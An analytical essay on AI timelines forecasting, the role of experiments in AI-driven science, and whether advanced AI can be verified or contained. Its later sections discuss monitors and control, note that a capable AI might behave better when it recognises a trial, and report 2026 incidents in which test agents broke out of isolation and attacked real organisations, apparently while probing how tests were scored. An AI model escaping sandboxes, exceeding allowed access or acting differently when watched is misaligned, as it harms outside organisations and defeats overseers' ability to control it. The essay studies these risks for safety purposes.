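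Much more evidence arrived in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warns in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that results without them could contain errors. A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a formal statement is true, though a person still has to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims. Human experts have to check the other manuscripts, and they read far more slowly than the model writes.

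People have already been too quick to believe such claims. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that the model had found solutions other mathematicians had already published. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Human checking can also fail on a large scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, its mathematics test for AI, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

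Reasoning can go very far in mathematics without experiments because a proof depends only on its premises. This is weak evidence that it can go as far in biology, where the truth of a claim about an enzyme depends on how the enzyme behaves.

### Laboratories and clinical trials

In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, Claude was reasoning from the results of years of laboratory work. It may still have contributed something important, but the case can't show that a model could have made the discovery without those results.

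Automated laboratories shorten the delay by running more experiments at once. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments, run by robots, on making a protein without living cells. After about 36,000 reactions in six rounds, the cost of making the protein was 40 per cent below the previous best. GPT-5 used the results of each round to improve the next, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But it needed tens of thousands of quick, cheap reactions to improve the production of one protein, so the work is stronger evidence that AI can speed up testing than that it can do without it.

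More experiments don't help if nobody interprets them correctly. In 2023 researchers reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They attributed the error partly to software that had misread the X-ray measurements.

Clinical trials are slower still. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for a lung disease and design a drug, and reached a candidate, rentosertib, in about 18 months. The results of a trial with 71 patients appeared in June 2025, more than four years later. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on a placebo had lost 20 millilitres. The groups were small, and larger trials must confirm the benefit. Even if the design stage had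 taken no time, patients would have had the drug at most 18 months sooner.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in clinical trials. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first phase, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical average of at most about 65 per cent. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 per cent succeeded, close to the usual rate. The samples were small, but the results fit the idea that AI has become better at designing molecules than at choosing which proteins to target.

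These figures can't show what later systems will do, because trials always test drugs designed with older technology. In December 2025 the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a treatment for psoriasis, had succeeded in two large trials. The drug's designers had used physical simulations of binding in the 2010s. The first large trials of drugs designed with the AI systems of 2026 may not finish until the 2030s.

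Later AI systems might shorten some of the tests themselves. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to replace much of the animal testing of antibody drugs with computer models and lab-grown human tissue. Companies have years of results from testing antibodies in animals and people, and an AI could use them to learn the signs that an antibody is harmful. It would have far fewer results to learn from for a drug that works in a new way.

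## What the views imply for forecasting advanced AI

How much AI has to wait for experiments affects how fast it could change the world. Forecasters also try to predict when advanced AI will arrive and what a particular system will do. Someone who thinks the world is too complicated to calculate can still forecast an arrival date, because that takes much less knowledge than predicting a system's behaviour.

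### Extending a trend

Forecasters usually predict when advanced AI will arrive by measuring AI's abilities over several years, fitting a curve and extending it. They don't have to simulate the researchers, chip factories and investors behind the curve, because the trend reflects their combined effect, much as temperature reflects the motion of molecules. The forecast holds as long as that effect continues.

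The best-known series comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is 5.9 doublings in 29 months, or one every 4.9 months. At the same rate, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in about November 2027. METR later cut some recent figures by up to 20 per cent, which would delay this date by about three months.

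The choice of which period to extrapolate from matters more. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach a working month in late 2028. METR's January figures show it doubling every 89 days since 2024, and at that rate it would reach a working month at the end of 2026. New measurements can no longer show which rate is right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models reached that level in spring 2026.

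A trend breaks when its causes change. AI progress could slow if companies ran short of chips, electricity or money, or if governments slowed development on purpose. Progress would speed up if AI accelerated AI research.

The curve can also continue without reflecting similar progress in real research. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. He uses data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real research task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's series.

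### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028.

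Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, so in August the AI Futures Project added a forecast based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. Forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident.

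Three months later, the group changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed could be 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

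Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speedup by November. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose, working alone, over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The agreement between their three earlier methods was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, perhaps because the same people had guessed the inputs for all of them.

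The new evidence is also hard to check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt METR's independence because METR relies on Anthropic for access.

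METR's results don't necessarily contradict Naam's. Naam looks at how much AI can do on its own, while METR measured how fast a company improves its models, mostly with AI as an assistant. An assistant can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't finish a month-long project alone.

Other forecasters expect later dates. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly change the date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) predates the Anthropic study. It notes that in the AI Futures Project's model at the time, one assumption about the shape of the time-horizon curve could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

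The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. Lifland and his colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. But automating all white-collar work is also a high bar, so most of the disagreement is about how soon such AI will arrive.

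Caution has not always made forecasts more accurate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation AI would need and when companies could afford it. Her median date was 2053. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2023 revision moved the date to 2043, which now looks late too.

### Thinking time and waiting time

The pace of change after a capability arrives depends partly on how much of research is thinking. Suppose thinking takes up a share *s* of research time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, while experiments take up the rest and go no faster. Research that used to take a year then takes *s*/*k* + 1 − *s* years, so the overall speed-up is

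1/(*s*/*k* + 1 − *s*).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. The last column of the table shows what happens if AI also makes experiments five times as fast.

| Share of thinking | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | Unlimited *k* | *k* = 100, experiments 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 9.5 |
| *s* = 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 | 51 |

Once AI has made thinking a hundred times as fast, shortening experiments speeds up research far more than making thinking even faster. AI might also make some experiments unnecessary by predicting their results, so a forecast that treats experiment time as fixed probably underestimates the pace of progress.

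Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of *s* in AI research, where the experiments are mostly training runs. In informal polls, staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, though Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. If *k* is 12 and AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, *s* is about 0.45, and even infinitely fast thinking would raise the overall speed-up only to 1.8. If *k* is only 3, *s* is about 0.62 and the ceiling is 2.6. For the same 1.7 speed-up, a higher *k* therefore leaves less room for further gains, unless AI also shortens the experiments.

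METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis that would have helped outsiders estimate *s*.

Much of the disagreement over speed is about the value of *s*. Hutter's argument that computing speed could double without limit within four years assumes that *s* is 1. The *AI 2027* scenario needs a high *s*, at least at first. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that the scenario's AI systems become superintelligent inside a data centre, where factories and regulations hardly slow them down. But the AI Futures Project has since added the time needed to train new models to its calculations, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

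Amodei's 2024 forecast of a tenfold speed-up in biology would require an *s* of at least 0.9 if experiments stayed as slow as they are now, but he expects AI to speed them up too. He called for the AI industry to slow down in September 2026 so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This suggests he doesn't expect experiments alone to slow AI research enough for safety measures to catch up.

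The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adapt slowly and need experience with a technology before they can trust it with dangerous tasks. This corresponds to an *s* well below one half in the formula.

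These views conflict less than they seem to, because *s* differs between activities. It could be high for programming and low for running hospitals. AI research could then speed up dramatically while most of the economy changed slowly, at least until the resulting AI systems found ways to shorten the slow steps.

### Room above the human level

Some critics argue that there is little left to gain from being smarter, because predicting further ahead requires exponentially more measurements and considering exponentially more possibilities. If they are right, fast research would matter less. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but replies that people may be far from reaching them.

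Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps. In one example, a professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main mistake was believing the government's promises to close unproductive plants ruthlessly. Less skilled experts considered only inflation and unemployment, and relied mostly on ideology. Computer models can include tens of thousands of variables, so an AI might combine far more causes than any person and correct its model after each mistake.

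Gains in forecasting might not require enormous models. Superforecasters can predict much further ahead than ordinary forecasters, though Sotala thinks they probably don't consider vastly more factors. Their performance is good evidence that ordinary forecasters are well below the limit of what can be predicted. But because this comparison is only between people, it can't show how far a machine could surpass the best of them.

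Sotala's account of expertise also gives a reason for caution, because it holds that people become experts only where they get good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get it, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists often perform poorly despite long experience. An AI would face the same shortage of feedback on questions whose answers take years to learn. Sotala still concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that nobody can rule out that it would do so quickly.

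### Predicting a smarter mind

Vinge, a science fiction writer, doubted that anyone could describe what a superhuman mind would do, because an author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to work out its best ideas. He thought the same problem would prevent people from foreseeing events after the Singularity.

Yampolskiy later turned this into a short proof. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its goals, even if they know the goals. Anyone who could would be able to make all the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter.

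The proof rules out predicting every decision, but people might still predict most of them. It also assumes that the predictor has no help. A programmer with an exact copy of a chess program, for example, can find its next move by running the copy, without being good at chess.

People can also predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that he could not guess Kasparov's moves against a weaker player but could be confident that Kasparov would win. Chess ratings make such predictions exact. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of

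1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99.

Greater skill sometimes makes individual actions more predictable too. If only one move avoids checkmate, a beginner might play anything, but a strong engine will play that move.

Predicting that an engine will win depends on knowing that it is trying to win and what counts as winning. If nobody knows what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, knowing that it is very capable does little to help predict the outcome.

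### Whether an unforeseeable future is new

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects that an unpredictable future is nothing special. He argues that if a singularity is a point beyond which people cannot predict, the stock market and much of the weather are always passing through one. Qualitative surprises are also common in history. Hardly anyone in the 1440s, for example, imagined a society in which most people could read.

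One reply is that markets and weather are unpredictable only in their details. Share prices have risen over the long run, and climate scientists' estimates of warming differ by only a few degrees. A Singularity might make even the broad features of the world unpredictable, including whether human beings would still exist. The spread of literacy is a partial precedent because it also changed society's broad features, but it took centuries, so each generation could adjust its expectations. Szabo's comparison is fair if AI changes the world over several decades, but a change within a year or two would leave people little time to adjust.

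Some Singularitarians believe both that enough intelligence could calculate the world and that nobody can foresee what follows the Singularity. These beliefs are compatible, because the laws of nature could be computable even if people lack the data and computing power to use them. But anyone who holds both should be wary of promising that the Singularity will end ageing or hunger, because they would need to know what the new minds will want as well as what they will be able to do.

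A superintelligence would have to predict its rivals and successors, since they would be part of the world it was calculating, and it might be no better at this than people would be at predicting it. Building such minds could therefore make the world harder to calculate for everyone, including the minds themselves.

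## What the views imply for keeping advanced AI under human control

People might be able to keep a superintelligence under control without predicting its every move, as long as they know it will not do serious harm. Whether anyone can establish this before running the system depends partly on what a computer can work out about other programs and partly on how well people can model the world in which the system will act.

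### Why no checker can judge every program

The logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written. A computer can easily check whether a program's text contains the word "delete", but no method can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file.

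Suppose there were a perfect safety checker that could read any program and output "safe" or "unsafe". *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that would defeat it. The program runs the checker on its own text, then does harm if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if the verdict is "unsafe". Turing's program defeats a perfect halting checker in the same way.

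### The argument that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. A machine is containable, in the paper's sense, if a control program can block it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. The control program must therefore decide whether a given program, with the state of the world as its input, will do harm.

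No general method can determine whether a program will do harm, and the proof uses the halting problem. For any program T, one can write a second program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then carries out a harmful act. The second program does harm if and only if T stops. Anyone who could always tell whether a program does harm could therefore always tell whether T stops, which Turing proved impossible.

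The proof is correct, but it is about all programs, and a superintelligence would be one particular program. Alfonseca and his colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence can run any other program and can harm people. Someone could then tell it to run T and harm people afterwards, and nobody could work out in general whether the harm would follow. But a superintelligence that can harm people might still refuse every request to do so. It would then do no harm whether or not T stops, and the proof would no longer apply. Yampolskiy, who doubts that people could control a superintelligence, also notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the result holds only for arbitrary programs.

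Alfonseca and his colleagues also compared containment with the busy beaver problem, which was then unsolved even for machines with five states. They thought a superintelligence would be harder still to analyse. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that any such machine that stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that nobody could ever analyse a particular machine.

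Alfonseca and his colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without proof that these won't start a nuclear war, and are confident for practical purposes that they won't. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. This worry is reasonable, but it comes from how capable the machine would be, not from the theorem.

### Checking only some programs

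A checker can avoid Rice's theorem by approving only the programs it can prove safe, though it will then reject some safe programs too. Linux has used such a checker since 2014 for small programs that users want to run inside the operating system's core. It rejects a program unless it can show that the program will stop and use only the memory it is allowed. Bugs in the checker have sometimes let bad programs through, but undecidability has not prevented it from being useful.

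Engineers can also choose to build programs that are easy to check. Melo and his colleagues suggest starting with components that have a proven property and combining them in ways that preserve it. For example, each layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. A language model runs such a network repeatedly until it produces a stop signal. That signal might never come, so programmers set a maximum length. An agent that keeps calling the language model adds another loop, which needs its own limit.

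If a system always stops and its input has a fixed length, a computer could in principle test every input, but in practice there are far too many. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a "judge" function that checks each output before the system acts on it and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless one. This works even if nobody understands how the rest of the system produces its outputs.

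They acknowledge that making a system stop does not make it safe. A program may send an order to a factory or start another program before it stops. The judge also has to know which outputs are harmful, and whether an output such as "increase the dose" is harmful depends on the patient.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that checkable programs would be too limited to be superintelligent, because a superintelligence needs a language in which it can write any program, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. But some programs written in such a language can be checked. Researchers wrote seL4, the core of an operating system, in C, which can express any computation, and in 2009 they proved that it meets its specification. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter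 that carries people. However, seL4 has only about 9,000 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. A large AI model is vastly bigger, and nobody has written down exactly what it should do. It is therefore an open practical question whether a superintelligence could belong to a class of programs that people can check.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to give AI systems the kind of safety guarantee that engineers already give for aircraft. Their proposal has three parts:

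- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a proof that it fails with at most some small probability.

They argue that testing alone can't provide such assurance. OpenAI and outside experts tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

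The verifier lets people use proofs from an AI they don't trust. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and a program that short can be inspected by people. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, who contributed to the proposal, describes a small example. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary program code, and a proof then showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data.

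Proving that a program adds correctly requires no world model, because the specification covers only inputs and outputs. But a rule such as "never injure a patient" covers what happens after the output, so proving that a system follows it requires assumptions about the patient.

### A proof about an insulin pump

Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump, and the specification is that blood glucose must never fall below 4 millimoles per litre. A much simplified world model might contain three assumptions:

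1. The sensor never reads more than 1 unit above the true glucose level.
2. Each dose unit of insulin lowers glucose by at most 2.5.
3. Nothing else lowers glucose.

Let *g* be the sensor reading and *a* the number of dose units still active from earlier injections. The verifier lets the AI inject a further *u* dose units only if

*g* − 1 − 2.5(*a* + *u*) ≥ 4.

The true level is at least *g* − 1, and the insulin can lower it by at most 2.5(*a* + *u*), so the level stays at 4 or above. This proof holds for every possible reading and for any AI that proposes the doses, however complicated.

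With a reading of 10 and no active insulin, the rule allows 2 dose units. Suppose the patient then goes for a run, which makes each dose unit lower glucose by 3.5 instead of 2.5. If the true level was 9, it falls to 2, which is dangerously low. The proof is valid, but one of its assumptions was false for this patient that afternoon.

The designers could more cautiously assume that each dose unit might lower glucose by as much as 4. The rule then allows only 1.25 dose units at the same reading, which keeps the runner at 4 or above but gives the patient too little insulin on an ordinary day. If the designers assumed that insulin might have an unlimited effect, the only permitted dose would be zero, and a person with type 1 diabetes dies without insulin. A better specification would also forbid glucose from staying too high, but if the model allows for a wide enough range of effects, no dose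 will satisfy both requirements. A filter like the one Melo and his colleagues propose has the same problem, because there may be no harmless output to substitute.

### Whether anyone has a good enough model

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could collect enough data on the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the biological models some proposals need would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He points out that scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

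Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be complete. It needs only enough detail for the specification, and it can describe its own uncertainty. For example, it could specify a range of things that a person might do, and the verifier would then have to show that the AI is safe for all of them. They also give a formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of a relevant error is at most *ε* at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model for *n* steps, then it meets the specification in reality with a probability of at least

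(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

A pump that acts every five minutes takes about 105,000 steps a year. If *ε* is one in a million, the guarantee for a year is about 90 per cent, but if *ε* is one in a hundred thousand, it is only about 35 per cent. Guarantees over long periods therefore need extremely reliable models. The proof can't supply *ε*, which has to come from observations of patients, and these are least informative about situations that have not yet occurred.

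They next reply that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that good enough world models must then be possible. But an AI that can correct its course may succeed with a rough model. It also needs to find only one harmful plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out all of them. Even if the AI had an excellent model, people might not be able to read it.

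Dalrymple and his colleagues make a stronger argument when they point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. The insulin example supports this, because a doctor who read the three assumptions would quickly ask about exercise. However, people may see the word "guaranteed" and not read the assumptions.

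Improving a model's average accuracy is not enough to fix this. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because mistakes in observation, memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions. A model of the pump could predict glucose very well on nearly all days and still fail on the days when the patient runs.

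Proofs are most convincing where people have designed the thing they are modelling. The rules of a programming language are exact, so seL4 was a good candidate. Even there, the proof covers only what the model includes. Dalrymple and his colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems through physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out.

### What Safeguarded AI has changed and produced

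The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act only after a verifier had approved a proof of safety, and to persuade the world to deploy such AI only with a gatekeeper. By April 2025, nine teams were working on quantitative guarantees for practical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

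In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to a toolkit that lets AI agents write mathematical models and proofs that people can inspect.

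The programme's aims changed too. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new plan. She writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes.

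According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had committed £22 million by December 2026 to eight projects testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. It was still building and testing the toolkit, and the results it reported from outside computing were preparatory. For instance, one team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and identified promising uses. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge it a failure.

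ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for these changes and does not say that the world models proved inadequate. Still, the programme has moved from power grids and supply chains towards software, where Dickson's objection is weakest. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also supports verified software, but argues that it cannot replace other work on AI safety. Secure software would make it harder for an AI to break into a bank, but it wouldn't stop the AI from giving a harmful order it had permission to give.

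### Control without a complete model

Where nobody can model the world well enough to prove that an AI is safe, people can limit what it does, watch the results and correct its mistakes. For example, a shop could let an AI agent approve refunds of up to £50 for one customer in a hundred. The shop could record every decision and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. This doesn't require a theory of the shop's customers, as long as staff notice errors while they are still small and reversible.

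Such trials also show roughly how often errors occur. If 3,000 refunds pass without a serious error, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But a rate just below that could still mean nearly a thousand serious errors in a day of a million refunds. The estimate also holds only if later cases resemble those in the trial. Customers may learn how to trick the agent, much as drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A capable AI might also recognise a trial and behave better while it lasts.

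Like any feedback loop, this kind of oversight fails when errors are irreversible or are discovered too late. Errors can also happen too fast for people to correct. When the electricity systems of Spain and Portugal failed in April 2025, the final collapse took less than a minute. Only automatic equipment can respond that quickly, and engineers have to use a model of the grid to decide beforehand how it should respond. An insulin pump can stop injecting but can't remove insulin already in the body, so it needs a model to predict that insulin's effect and stop early enough. Oversight therefore still needs some modelling, though less than proof does.

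Engineers can combine the two approaches. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together. The main controller might be a neural network that nobody fully understands. The monitor checks whether the observations still fit the model, and if they don't, a simpler backup takes over. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that learn a model they can also analyse formally, then use it to detect and correct departures from their designers' intentions. For the insulin pump, a monitor might notice that glucose was falling faster than the model allows and stop the injections. This would help only if the monitor detected the difference in time and the backup was safe in the new situation.

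### Tests that reached real systems

AI companies test dangerous abilities in isolated computer networks so that mistakes don't affect anything outside them. In 2026, several of these tests reached real systems. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

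Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions in September and contacted an outside chatbot.

In each case the developers' model of their own test environment was wrong, because the agents reached systems that the developers believed they could not reach. This is strong evidence against assuming isolation without verifying it, because a test network is small and its developers designed it themselves. A proof that the tests were harmless would have been worthless if it had assumed isolation. The cases don't show how often isolation fails, since companies run many tests and outsiders hear mainly about the failures. Several of the tests also gave the agents hacking tasks,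 which made a breach more likely than in ordinary use.

The Hugging Face case also shows how slow correction can be. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on the 16th. OpenAI found on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. It then contained them and later paused some of its training for two weeks. The delay was short enough for correction to work this time, but it might not have been if the agents had copied themselves widely or done irreparable damage.

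### What each view recommends

People who think the relevant parts of the world can be modelled well have reason to demand proof of safety before deployment. Tegmark argues in *Provably Safe AI* that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell a drug without evidence about its risks. If the models are wrong, regulators might approve a dangerous system because its proof was valid for an inaccurate model of the world. If nobody could produce an adequate proof, the law would amount to a ban on AGI. Some supporters might welcome a ban, but it would work only if other countries had the same rule.

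People who doubt that such models are possible have reason to favour small deployments, close monitoring and reversible actions. This approach has worked for many technologies, and it can begin before anyone has a theory of how AI affects society. It fails if the first serious error is too fast to stop or impossible to reverse. Competing companies may also expand a deployment before they have the evidence from the small one.

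Anyone who accepts that containment is impossible has a reason not to build a superintelligence. The theorem does not justify accepting this, so relying on it alone could mean giving up large benefits, such as faster medical research, for a bad reason. Practical doubts about control are a better argument for waiting, and unlike a proof of impossibility, they could be resolved by new safety methods.

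A Singularitarian who expects a superintelligence to calculate almost everything may conclude that monitoring it is pointless, because it would foresee every safeguard. On this view, its goals must be right before anyone switches it on. But if its foresight turned out to be limited, it would have to guess which of its actions people were watching, and it could guess wrong. People would then have neglected safeguards that could have worked.

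Critics such as Landgrebe and Smith think AGI is impossible, so they see no need to prepare for losing control of it. Preparing would waste some money and talent if they are right, but if they are wrong and nobody has prepared, people would have to invent the safeguards after the system was running.
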